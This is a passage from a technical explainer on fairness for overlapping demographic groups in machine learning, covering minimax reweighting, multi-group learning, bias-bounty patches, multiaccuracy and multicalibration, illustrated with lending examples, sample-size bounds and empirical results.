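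An unfinished search cannot rule out violations among the remaining groups, and during training each search had only five minutes. Hsu and colleagues add that even when a solver reports that no violating group exists, this is not a sound proof of fairness, because rounding errors and the shortcuts that make commercial solvers fast can cause mistakes. Any violating group the solver finds is easy to verify by counting.

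Like raking, exact search over conjunctions needs discrete attributes, so age has to be split into bands, and the choice of bands can change which group is identified as the worst treated. Training scales much worse than auditing because the solver has to find the classifier as well as the group. A lender with a large model could use the solver only for auditing and use ordinary weighted training for the learner's turn.

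## Lowering each group's error instead of equalising rates

Suppose a lender's model is wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, and no available model has an error rate below 18% for women. Equalising the error rates then means raising the rate for men to at least 18%.

Some researchers aim for low error in every group instead of equal rates across groups. Minimax fairness means choosing the model whose worst-off group has the lowest possible error. Multi-group learning has a stricter goal, which is a single model that does nearly as well on every group as the best model for that group alone. Suppose no model can get the error for women below 18%. A minimax model could leave men at 18% too, because they would not be worse off than women. Multi-group learning would not allow that if another model got men's error down to 10%.

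### Minimax reweighting

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, find the minimax model by playing a game between a learner and a regulator. Each group k has a weight λ_k, which starts at the group's share of the population. In every round:

1. The learner trains the model that minimises Σ_k λ_k × error_k.
2. The regulator multiplies each λ_k by e^(η × error_k), where η is a step size.

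As in reductions, the final classifier is a random mixture of the models from all rounds.

The lender weights each person's training example by dividing each λ_k by the group's share of applicants and adding up the results for all the groups that person belongs to. Suppose it lists women (half of applicants), men (half) and over-60s (a fifth). The first model is wrong for 20% of women, 10% of men and 40% of over-60s. With η = 1, the regulator multiplies the groups' weights λ_k by 1.22, 1.11 and 1.49. The second model's error rates are 18%, 12% and 30%, so the next factors are 1.20, 1.13 and 1.35.

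| Training weight per person | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older women | 2.00 | 2.71 | 3.48 |
| Younger women | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| Older men | 2.00 | 2.60 | 3.26 |
| Younger men | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.25 |

An older woman gets weight both as a woman (1.46 by round 3) and as someone over 60 (2.01). Older people count double even in round 1 because they belong to two listed groups. Someone in no listed group would have a weight of zero, so the list should cover everyone.

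Diana and colleagues also give a relaxed version, in which the lender sets a ceiling on every group's error and minimises overall error within that limit. Everyone starts with the same weight, and the algorithm adds weight to a group's members only after the group's error has exceeded the ceiling. This version can also limit false positive rates. Pure minimax is useless for that because refusing everyone gives every group a false positive rate of zero.

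Neither version gives examples negative weights, so the method never reverses a training label as reductions sometimes do. If the learner always finds the best model for the current weights, the basic version comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-group error after ln K/(2ε²) rounds, where K is the number of groups. For ε = 0.01, that is about 15,000 rounds for 20 groups and 55,000 for 59,049. The relaxed version's bound is about 250 billion rounds for 20 groups. Exact learners exist for linear regression but generally not for classification, where Diana and colleagues call their algorithm a "principled heuristic".

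They compared the basic minimax model with Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, set to equalise error rates, on COMPAS groups defined by race and by sex. On the training set, the minimax model's error was about 32.5% for the worst group and as low as 29.5% for others. The equalised model's error was 38% to 39% for every group, so every group was worse off. In a separate test of the relaxed version, limiting every group's false positive rate to 5% gave an overall error of 39%, and limiting it to zero gave 44%.

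### Matching the best model for each group

If groups do not overlap, a lender can train a separate model for each. But an older woman belongs to two groups, and the best model for women may disagree with the best model for over-60s. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, formalise the goal as

error of f on g ≤ lowest error on g of any model in H + ε, for every group g,

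where H is a benchmark family such as linear classifiers. The classifier f usually has to come from outside H, because no single linear classifier may suit every group.

For ordinary error, such an f always exists, because predicting each person's more likely label is the best decision for that person and so for every group they belong to. When error is measured as the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, such an f may not exist. The weight of a mistake then depends on how many positives and negatives the group contains, so approving an older woman could lower the sum for women but raise it for people over 60.

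Rothblum and Yona give a learning algorithm whose data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (Tosh and Hsu, 2021) gives two other methods that need less data. One, Prepend, builds an ordered list of rules. The other treats each pairing of a group with a model as an "expert" that is active only for the group's members. It works through the training examples, shifting weight towards experts that predict well when active, then classifies each new person with a randomly chosen active expert.

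The table shows how the sample bounds grow, omitting logarithms and the allowed probability of failure. The smallest group's share of the population is γ.

| | Bound grows with | If ε halves | If γ halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rothblum and Yona | 1/(ε⁸γ) | 256 times | 2 times |
| Prepend | 1/(ε³γ²) | 8 times | 4 times |
| Sleeping experts | 1/(ε²γ) | 4 times | 2 times |

With ten evenly split binary attributes, moving from single-attribute groups to cells divides γ by at least 512. The bound for sleeping experts grows by the same factor, and the bound for Prepend grows by a factor of more than 260,000. Tosh and Hsu leave open whether any of their methods can run efficiently when there are too many groups and models to try one by one.

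### Patching a finished classifier

Prepend can also repair an existing classifier. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) independently developed the same update for this purpose in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*. When someone finds a group g and a model h that makes fewer mistakes on g than the current classifier, the lender adds a new rule to the front of the list. The rule applies h to applicants in g and leaves everyone else to the existing rules.

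Decisions outside g stay the same, so overall error falls by exactly

P(g) × (current error on g − error of h on g).

If the lender accepts only patches that lower overall error by at least ε, it can accept at most 1/ε patches, because the error can't fall below zero.

A patch for one group can still harm another that overlaps it. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 500 are women, 200 are over 60, and 100 are both. The lender first patches its predictions for the over-60s with a model that is wrong for 20% of them. It then patches its predictions for women with a model that does well on younger women but makes twice as many mistakes on older women as the first patch did. This raises the error rate for the over-60s above 20%.

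| Error rate | Women | Over-60s | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 32% | 40% | 24% |
| After the patch for over-60s | 28% | 20% | 20% |
| After the patch for women | 20% | 30% | 16% |
| After the repair | 16% | 20% | 14% |

The second patch lowers overall error but undoes half of the over-60s' gain. The lender repairs this by treating its earlier classifiers as candidate patches. The classifier from before the second patch is better for over-60s, so the lender adds a rule at the front of the list that sends them back to it. The rule points to an earlier place in the list, so the lender does not need to store a second copy of that classifier. In this example the repair also helps women, because women over 60 get the better model back.

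A repair can damage a third group, which then needs its own repair. The process must end because each repair also lowers overall error by at least a minimum amount. When it ends, with high probability, no patched group's error exceeds its lowest earlier level by more than ε/P(g). Like a limit on size-weighted gaps, this guarantee is weak for small groups.

The lender cannot avoid this back-and-forth by sorting the rules in advance by group size and error rate. Tosh and Hsu construct two populations with the same group sizes and error rates, but no single ordered list of rules works for both.

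### Inviting outsiders to find the patches

Globus-Harris and colleagues designed their framework for bias bounties, contests that reward outsiders for finding groups a model serves badly. Twitter ran one in 2021 for its image-cropping algorithm, with written entries and human judges. The new framework requires participants to submit both a group and a model that predicts better for it. This rules out complaints about groups whose predictions nobody can improve, and lets the organiser check and install the improvement automatically. If rewards are proportional to the fall in overall error, the organiser can also cap the total payout in advance.

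The organiser tests submissions on records it has held back. Participants could gradually tailor their entries to chance patterns in those records, but they learn only whether each entry passed, which limits how much they can find out. For U submissions and a failure probability of δ, it is enough to hold back

n ≥ 65 × ln(2U/δ)/ε³

records. With ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 690 million records for 1,000 submissions and 1.1 billion for a million. The number of submissions hardly matters, but the precision is very expensive.

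The framework's theorem guarantees that the process ends at a classifier that is either close to optimal or that no participant has managed to improve by more than ε. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) overstates this result as guaranteed convergence to the optimal model. It also reports concerns that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the findings.

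Patches also cannot make up for missing data. If the records contain few typical members of a group, or lack the features that would predict their outcomes, no submitted patch will lower the group's error. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest treating persistently high error on a group as a sign that the organisation needs better data about it.

### Patching on census data

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the method on four prediction tasks using 2018 census records from New York, Oregon, Texas and Florida, with between 21,918 and 196,966 people in each. They started with a deliberately crude classifier and proposed patches for 11 overlapping groups: six by race, two by sex and three by age. Each patch was a decision tree trained only on members of its group.

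Error generally fell substantially, overall and within groups, and repairs were common. In New York, several repairs returned members of racial groups to the version of the list from just after the patch for older people. That version was more accurate for them than the trees trained on their own groups, which have little data to learn from when the groups are small.

In Oregon, the error for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders rose markedly when patches for young and middle-aged people were added, because the repair step protects only groups that already have a patch. In New York, reordering the patches changed the final overall error by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error for Black people by 6.5 points. The reported errors may be slightly too low, because they were measured on the same held-back records used to decide which patches to accept.

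A computer can also search for the patches. Globus-Harris and colleagues train a model with three possible answers: approve, refuse, or defer to the current classifier. The model gains a point for correcting one of the classifier's mistakes, loses one for changing a correct decision, and scores zero for deferring. The patched group is everyone for whom the model does not defer. In 13 states, this search usually stopped after two to five rounds. Although it did not target the 11 demographic groups, the resulting classifier's error on them was on average only 1.8 percentage points higher than with the hand-chosen patches.

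### Choosing group weights for a fairness measure

Minimax reweighting can focus too heavily on one group when there are many, and it gives the user no control over other fairness measures, such as demographic parity. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization: An Efficient Bilevel Framework* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) also weights the groups, but chooses the weights to improve whichever fairness measure the user picks. An inner problem trains a model with the current weights, and an outer problem adjusts the weights to improve the chosen measure. The algorithm estimates how a small change in each weight would change the trained model, so it can update the model and the weights together.

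Each group has one weight for all its members, whatever their labels. Under standard conditions on the training loss, the trained model is therefore Pareto-efficient, meaning no other model of the same type has a lower loss for one group without a higher loss for another. Kamiran and Calders' weights also depend on the label, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

The main experiments used three census datasets of 1.4 to 3.2 million people, split by state and year. The table gives average test results for 102 of these subsets, with women and men as the groups. The unfairness measure compares the scores of people from different groups who have similar labels.

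| Strategy | Accuracy | Unfairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bilevel weights | 76.3% | 0.295 |
| Same weight for each group | 76.4% | 0.343 |
| More weight for smaller groups | 76.3% | 0.347 |
| Minimax | 76.3% | 0.337 |
| Train on one group, keep the fairer model | 75.9% | 0.318 |

The bilevel method reduced unfairness with almost no loss of accuracy. But only the first and last strategies used the unfairness measure to choose a model, and they took the top two places. The comparison therefore mainly shows that it helps to optimise the measure used for evaluation.

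Tanji and colleagues also combined two age bands, nine racial categories and two sexes into up to 36 groups, but only to measure running time. Their groups are always disjoint, so the method has not been tested on overlapping ones. The default solver for smaller problems ran out of memory at 25,000 people on a laptop, so they also developed a version that trains on small batches.

### Large gaps can remain

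A model can meet the goal of minimax fairness or multi-group learning and still have very different error rates across groups. If the best available model is wrong for 40% of applicants over 60 and 10% of other applicants, a lender that uses it meets both goals, even though older applicants are four times as likely to get a wrong decision.

Diana and colleagues reply that closing such a gap would mean adding errors for younger people without removing any for older ones, which critics call levelling down. Their example is predicting which children are at risk of abuse, where most of the families are disadvantaged and extra errors for one group do not compensate another. Their objection holds mathematically, because if some model gives every group the same error rate, no group has a higher error rate under the minimax model.

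Minimax fairness can still leave some groups worse off than before. When Diana and colleagues used it to predict crime rates in the Communities data, the mean squared error for mostly white communities rose from 0.005 to nearly 0.02 as the error for mostly Black communities fell. That increase allowed an improvement for the worst-off group, whereas equalising rates can raise one group's error without helping any other group.

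The reply is weaker if the lender controls what counts as the best available model. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wants to discriminate could remove the features that identify a group, or choose a benchmark family in which every model performs badly for that group. A lender can produce the same effect through neglect, by never collecting the information that would show which older applicants are likely to repay.

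A classifier can also minimise a group's error and still make one-sided decisions. Suppose 40% of a group would repay a loan, but the lender cannot predict which members from its data. Refusing the whole group then gives the lowest possible error, 40%, but turns away every member who would have repaid. Equal opportunity would reveal this problem, and the relaxed minimax method could limit it by capping false negative rates, but a goal based only on overall error would do neither.

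## Correcting scores group by group

A lender can also correct the scores behind its decisions. If a model gives a set of applicants an average score of 0.30 and 42% of them repay, the lender can raise their scores by 0.12. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed two standards for such corrections, multiaccuracy and multicalibration. They worried that a learning algorithm might improve its predictions mainly where a bank has the most to gain, and give everyone in a poorer community the same low score, including those who would repay.

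### Right on average and right at every score

Write s(x) for the score of a person with features x. Scores are multiaccurate within a tolerance α if, for every group g on a list,

|E[s(x) | g] − P(Y = 1 | g)| ≤ α.

Multicalibration applies the same test at each score value v:

|v − P(Y = 1 | g, s(x) = v)| ≤ α.

The definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because some scores belong to too few people to check.

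A hypothetical lender has 100 women and 100 men at each of two scores. The top two rows give the share who repay.

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with a score of 0.2 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| People with a score of 0.8 | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Average score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share who repay, all scores | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These scores are perfectly multiaccurate for women and men, and calibrated for the population as a whole. They still fail multicalibration, because they are too extreme for women and not extreme enough for men. A lender that approves everyone with a score of 0.8 expects 20% of its borrowers to default, but 30% of the women and 10% of the men do.

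The errors this correction can find depend on the list of groups. Suppose half of a group is certain to repay and the other half is certain to default. A score of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated on the group as a whole, and the error shows up only if the list includes one of the halves. Like Kearns and colleagues, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the list to sets that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. A set that someone picks out only after seeing the outcomes may have done better than its scores predicted by chance.

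Multicalibration does not guarantee that scores are informative. A lender could score every applicant with the repayment rate of their intersectional cell. Those scores would be multicalibrated for every group that the protected attributes define, but they wouldn't help the lender identify which applicants within a cell will repay.

### Shift, check and repeat

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues works like this:

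1. Start every score at 0.5, or take the scores of an existing model.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bands of width λ, and look at each combination of group and band, for example women with scores between 0.3 and 0.4. Skip combinations that hold less than a fraction αλ of the group.
3. Compare the average score in that set with the share of positive labels. If they differ by too much, add the difference to the score of everyone in the set, and cut off any score that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
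4. Go on until no set needs a correction, then give everyone in a band the band's average score.

The process has to end because every correction lowers the mean squared error, the average of (Y − s)². Take a set that makes up a share μ of the population and whose scores are too low by Δ on average. Adding Δ to those scores changes the error by

μ × (E[(Y − s − Δ)²] − E[(Y − s)²]) = μ × (Δ² − 2Δ × E[Y − s]) = −μΔ²,

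where the expectations cover the people in the set, so that E[Y − s] = Δ. Cutting off scores below 0 or above 1 can only reduce the error further.

Suppose the applicants with an average score of 0.30 and a repayment rate of 42% make up 5% of the population. Correcting their scores lowers the error by 0.05 × 0.12² = 0.00072. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below zero, so at most about 1,400 corrections of this size are possible. If every score starts at 0.5, the initial error is 0.25 and the limit is about 350.

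If every group holds at least a share γ of the population and every correction is at least α, there can be at most 1/(α³λγ) corrections. With α and λ both at 0.1, this limit is 200,000 when the smallest group is 5% of the population, and about 10 million for the 1,024 equal cells of ten binary attributes. Sampling error in the measured rates raises these limits by a constant factor. Multiaccuracy needs no bands, and its limit is 1/(α²γ), or 2,000 corrections for groups of at least 5%. The number of groups appears in neither formula and affects only how long each search takes.

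The corrections also sacrifice little accuracy, by the same argument. A lender can start from its best model, and each shift lowers the squared error. Only the final rounding to band averages can raise it again, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues bound the total loss by 6α. Parity constraints, by contrast, generally make an accurate model worse.

### Why one pass is not enough

As with patches to a classifier, correcting scores for one group can make them less accurate for an overlapping group. Suppose the four cells below are equally large, every score starts at 0.5, and the lender has listed two groups, women and over-60s. In each group, 40% actually repay.

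| Score | Older women | Younger women | Older men | Younger men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Women shifted by −0.10 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Over-60s shifted by −0.05 | 0.350 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Women shifted by +0.025 | 0.375 | 0.425 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| After many passes | 0.367 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.500 |
| True repayment rate | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

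Each correction leaves the other group off by half as much as before, so the process converges quickly, much as raking does. The final scores are right on average for both listed groups, but older women's scores are still almost 7 points too high. To fix that, the lender has to list older women as a group.

In multicalibration, shifting scores also moves people into other bands, which changes the sets the lender has to check. For multiaccuracy, the lender knows beforehand which averages it will compare, so it can use one sample for all of them. The sets in multicalibration depend on the current scores, which already reflect chance patterns in the sample. If the lender keeps checking against the same records, it may fit the scores to those patterns and mistake the result for calibration.

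Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reuse one sample instead of drawing a fresh one for every correction. Their algorithm submits its current average for a set and receives either "close enough" or a slightly noisy estimate of the true rate. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can influence the answers. Because the algorithm makes few corrections, the answers reveal little about individual records, and one sample is enough. The sample size they prove sufficient grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and with 1/(α^5.5 × γ^1.5). Halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45, and halving the smallest group's share γ multiplies it by about 2.8.

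### Correcting a model from outside

A customer who rents a model often has neither a list of groups nor the protected attributes. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, designed a method for this case that needs only the model's scores and a small labelled sample. As in the subgroup games, a learning algorithm does the searching:

1. Split people into those whom the original model scores above 0.5 and the rest.
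2. Using fresh data, fit a simple model h(x) that predicts the scoring error, s(x) − Y. Do this for everyone and for each half separately.
3. Keep the version for which the average of h(x) × (s(x) − Y) is largest. Stop if that average is at most α.
4. Otherwise multiply the scores by e^(−ηh(x)), where η is a step size, and rescale them to remain probabilities. Then return to step 2.

The average in step 3 runs over the whole population, so this version of multiaccuracy weights a group's error by its size. If a group is 1% of the population, the customer has to set α to 0.001 to keep the group's average error within 0.1.

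Kim, Ghorbani and Zou call the method's guarantee "do no harm". For any audited group that makes up at least a share γ of the population, the final classification error is at most three times the original error plus 4β, provided that α is no larger than βγ. With β = 0.01, the bound allows a group's error to rise from 5% to 19%. They consider this bound very pessimistic.

Their main experiment used a neural network that classifies faces as female or male. They trained it on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and it correctly classified 98.4% of new photographs from the same collection. They then corrected it on two other collections, LFW+a and PPB. LFW+a is 79% male and 95% non-Black, while PPB, which Buolamwini and Gebru built for their 2018 study, is roughly balanced by sex and skin colour. The auditing model was a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients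 small. It received a compressed version of each image and no information about race. The table gives error rates on test images.

| | Original | Corrected | Partly retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFW+a: women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| LFW+a: men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| LFW+a: Black women | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| PPB: women | 21.6% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| PPB: men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| PPB: dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |

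The correction took seven rounds on LFW+a and five on PPB, where it had only 855 labelled images. In the PPB test set, errors on dark-skinned women fell from 35 to 11 out of 88. The auditing model gave its highest error scores to women of both skin colours in the first round and to dark-skinned women in the second. Retraining the last two layers of the network usually did better, but it requires access to the network itself, and its advantage disappeared when labelled images were very scarce.

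On the 6,880 test images from LFW+a, the correction removed about 170 mistakes about women but added about 136 about men. The paper reports that the overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but its figures for women and men imply 4.9%, so 4.1% is probably a misprint.

The auditing model can correct only the mistakes it can find. Multiaccuracy guarantees a low classification error in a group only if some rule that the auditor can learn comes close to predicting the labels there. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where no such rule exists. Each person has a list of yes-or-no features set by independent coin flips, and the label equals the last feature. The groups depend only on how many features are "yes". A predictor that copies the first feature is right only half the time, but it is perfectly multiaccurate because the first and last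 features are "yes" equally often in every group.

No adjustment of a single multiaccurate predictor can rule out this kind of failure, but Casacuberta and colleagues prove that repeated training can. Their algorithm trains a series of multiaccurate predictors, each of which must also be multiaccurate among people who score alike on the average of the earlier ones. Combining the predictors cancels their separate errors and keeps what they share, and the result is multicalibrated.

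### How much data multicalibration takes

Theorists settled most of this question in 2026. They add up the errors over all score values and take the worst group:

max over g of Σ_v P(g, s = v) × |v − P(Y = 1 | g, s = v)| ≤ ε.

Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε² samples, since a lender can estimate the overall repayment rate and give it to everyone as their score. Calibrating across a fixed number of groups needs the same number of samples, up to a constant factor. A forecaster can divide people by exactly which groups they belong to and calibrate each part separately, as *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) points out for the version in which outcomes arrive one at a time. With k groups there are up to 2^k parts, so the constant factor can be large.

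*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ samples are necessary and sufficient once the list of groups can grow, even very slowly, as ε shrinks. The proof of necessity uses about 1/ε types of people, whose true rates rise steadily from one type to the next, and a short list of groups that prevents the model from treating different types alike. Roughly speaking, the model must then estimate each type's rate to within ε, which takes about 1/ε² people per type.

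The table compares the rates at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the number of groups. Its figures show how demanding the goals are relative to one another, but they are too rough for planning sample sizes.

| Goal | Samples grow with | ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary calibration, or a fixed list of groups | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random scores | 1/ε^(5/2) | 100,000 |
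| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | 1/ε^(8/3) | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1 million |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 100 trillion |

Calibrated multiaccuracy means that scores are multiaccurate for every group and calibrated for the population as a whole, like those of the hypothetical lender with two scores. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) established the two rates for this property, which apply to small families of groups. The property is enough for many of the theoretical uses of multicalibration, but the lender's table shows that scores with this property can still be badly miscalibrated for women.

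ε limits a group's average error multiplied by its share of the population, so small groups need a much smaller ε. To keep the average error within 0.1 in a cell that holds 1/1,024 of the population, ε has to be about 0.0001, which makes 1/ε³ about a trillion. This is a worst case over all possible lists of groups. If only the cells and the larger groups they form matter, the lender can estimate one rate per cell from about 100 people each, or about 100,000 in total, but everyone in a cell then gets the same score.

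### Scores that do not depend on a coin flip

Until June 2026, every algorithm known to reach the 1/ε³ rate produced randomized scores, so two identical applicants could receive different scores. Noarov and Roth (2026) object in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that this randomness makes a model hard to audit and fits poorly with the idea of a trustworthy score.

Drawing the random scores once and keeping them can break calibration. Suppose a lender has two equally common types of applicant, one that always defaults and one that always repays. Defaulters get a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 2/3 otherwise, and repayers get the reverse. These scores are calibrated, since a third of the people who score 1/3 repay, as do two thirds of those who score 2/3. Now suppose the lender draws one score for each type and keeps it. If both types get the same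 score, it is off by 1/6, because half of all applicants repay. If they get different scores, each score is off by at least 1/3.

The trouble comes from types that make up a large part of the population. For very rare types, the fixed coin flips average out, and for very common ones the lender can measure the repayment rate directly. Noarov and Roth cover everything in between by computing a confidence interval for each type and allowing only scores near it. Common types have narrow intervals, which leave the coin little influence. The resulting scores are fixed and need about

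(1/ε + log |G|)/ε²

samples, where |G| is the number of groups. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε is 100 and the natural logarithm of 59,049 is 11, so even all the gerrymandering groups of ten binary attributes add little. Calibrated multiaccuracy is different, as the table shows: there, fixed scores need more data than random ones.

### When the groups are too many to list

The algorithms with the best rates work through the groups one by one. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studies algorithms that can reach the groups only through a learning routine, which takes weighted records and returns the group that best fits the weights. The best earlier algorithms of this kind needed about 1/ε⁷ samples. Okoroafor's, published in October 2026, needs about d/ε³, where d is the VC dimension of the groups.

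Listing takes about 1/ε³ + d/ε² samples. With ε = 0.01 and d = 100, that is 2 million, compared with 100 million for the learning routine. Okoroafor proves that this gap is unavoidable when d is at least about 1/ε, unless the algorithm calls the routine an enormous number of times. The bound for his own algorithm is d/ε⁶ calls, or 100 trillion in this example.

Checking someone else's scores for multicalibration, as a regulator might, can be harder than training multicalibrated scores. A group's scores may be too high at some values and too low at others, so the regulator must add up the absolute errors. With m score values there are 2^m patterns of "too high" and "too low", and the group with the largest error may fit any of them. Okoroafor proves that, for some families of groups, even approximating the multicalibration error is NP-hard, although the learning routine runs fast.

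The regulator can get round this by looking for the worst group separately at each score value and adding up the results, which takes only 2m calls to the routine. The sum is never smaller than the true multicalibration error, so a low sum means the true error is also low, but a high sum may be a false alarm. If the list of groups is short, the regulator can check each group directly instead.

### Multicalibrated scores leave rates unequal

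Multicalibrated scores do not equalise selection rates or error rates when groups have different base rates (shares of positive labels). Suppose every score below is exactly right in both groups, so 20% of people who score 0.2 and 80% of those who score 0.8 repay. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.8.

| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share with a score of 0.8 | 50% | 75% |
| Share who would repay | 50% | 65% |
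| Approval rate | 50% | 75% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 43% |

Among people who would default, men are more than twice as likely as women to get a loan. More data will not change this gap, because the scores contain no errors.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, describe the conflict with a formula. Let F be the average score of a group's defaulters, and M the average amount by which its repayers' scores fall short of 1. If a share p of the group repays and the scores are right on average, then p = p × (1 − M) + (1 − p) × F, which gives

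M = F × (1 − p)/p.

Two groups with different values of p can have the same F and M only if F and M are both zero, meaning the scores predict everyone's outcome perfectly. The derivation uses only the group's average score, so multiaccuracy is already enough to cause the conflict.

A lender can equalise one of the two quantities while keeping its scores calibrated. In the example, F is 0.32 for women and 0.46 for men. Pleiss and colleagues show that the best available remedy is to withhold information about the group with the lower F. Here the lender would have to replace the scores of about three-quarters of the women, chosen at random, with 0.5, the average for women. Pleiss and colleagues find this unsatisfactory, especially in medicine or criminal justice.

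Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates need not be a sign of discrimination. In one example, a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight and two of those days respectively. The forecasts match how often it rained, but the days that stayed dry had an 80% forecast in the first city and a 20% forecast in the second. They also use the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi patients to equalise false positive rates would help nobody. But they accept that preferential treatment may be justified where a group's lower loan repayment rate results from past discrimination, which accurate scores would reproduce.

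The formula constrains scores, and a lender can treat its decisions separately. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibrated scores and equal error rates for the decisions based on them. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) uses this separation in a method for intersecting groups. The lender trains multicalibrated scores without any parity constraint, then imposes the constraint by post-processing. If the scores are multicalibrated for the groups, for a benchmark class of models and for some simple combinations of the two, the resulting classifier is about as accurate as the best fair model in that class. The lender then does not need the true probabilities, which the theory of the optimal fair classifier assumes are known. Multicalibration can be hard to reach in practice, however. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes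 that ordinary calibration sometimes gets closer to it on benchmark data than methods designed to achieve it.

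## Whether score correction helps in practice

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of whether correcting scores group by group improves real models. It covered more than 45,000 runs of correction algorithms on nine datasets. The corrections usually did little for models whose scores were already well calibrated. They helped poorly calibrated models a lot, but ordinary calibration often helped those models almost as much.

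### Nine datasets and 45,000 runs

Five of the datasets are tables of 10,000 to 200,000 records on subjects such as income and mortgages, two contain text, and two contain images. For each dataset, Hansen and colleagues chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as seniors or Black women, each containing more than 0.5% of the records.

They tested the original multicalibration algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a newer one by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao that treats correction as a game between two players. They also tested ordinary calibration methods, which make the same adjustment for everyone with the same score. Isotonic regression, for example, replaces scores with the share of positive labels among people with similar scores, without reversing the order of any two people.

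The table shows results for MEPS, a US survey of medical spending. Each entry gives the calibration error of the worst group, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Uncorrected | Original algorithm | Game-based algorithm | Isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.076 (86.4%) | 0.089 (86.4%) |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 (86.6%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.090 (86.6%) | 0.097 (86.3%) |
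| Random forest | 0.083 (86.3%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.101 (86.0%) | 0.084 (86.2%) |
| Decision tree | 0.166 (85.0%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) | 0.186 (83.8%) |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 (85.7%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) | 0.218 (84.7%) |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 (71.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) | 0.122 (83.1%) |

Neither multicalibration algorithm significantly improved the first three models. Both reduced the error of naive Bayes, but so did isotonic regression.

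The original algorithm's results are identical for all six models, probably because Hansen and colleagues let the share of training data reserved for correction range from 5% to 100%. At 100%, no data remain to train the model, so the choice of model makes no difference and the algorithm builds scores from scratch instead of correcting them. These scores are also barely informative. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17% of labels in MEPS are positive, so always predicting the more common label would be right 83% of the time.

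On three of the other tabular datasets, multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by at most 0.01 for models that were already well calibrated. The exception was a mortgage dataset, where it reduced that error by 0.03 to 0.07. Repeating the tabular experiments with different groups led to similar conclusions.

Larger models trained on text and images benefited more. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, and isotonic regression did so in four. For a model that classifies tissue images, the original algorithm cut this error from 0.07 to 0.02. For a language model that detects toxic comments, the original algorithm cut it from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression cut it to 0.032. Neither method made the language model less accurate.

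Hansen and colleagues recommend trying ordinary calibration first and then checking the worst group. Isotonic regression is fast and has no settings to tune. The multicalibration algorithms needed different settings for almost every dataset and model, and many settings brought no improvement.

### The cost of holding data back

A model that fits its training data closely looks well calibrated on those data for every group, even if it is badly calibrated on new people. A correction algorithm that uses only the training data therefore detects nothing to fix. The lender has to reserve some labelled records for correction, which leaves fewer for training.

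For a neural network on the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest worst-group calibration error by reserving 40% of the records for score correction, but the highest accuracy by reserving 10%. Accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower with 40% reserved.

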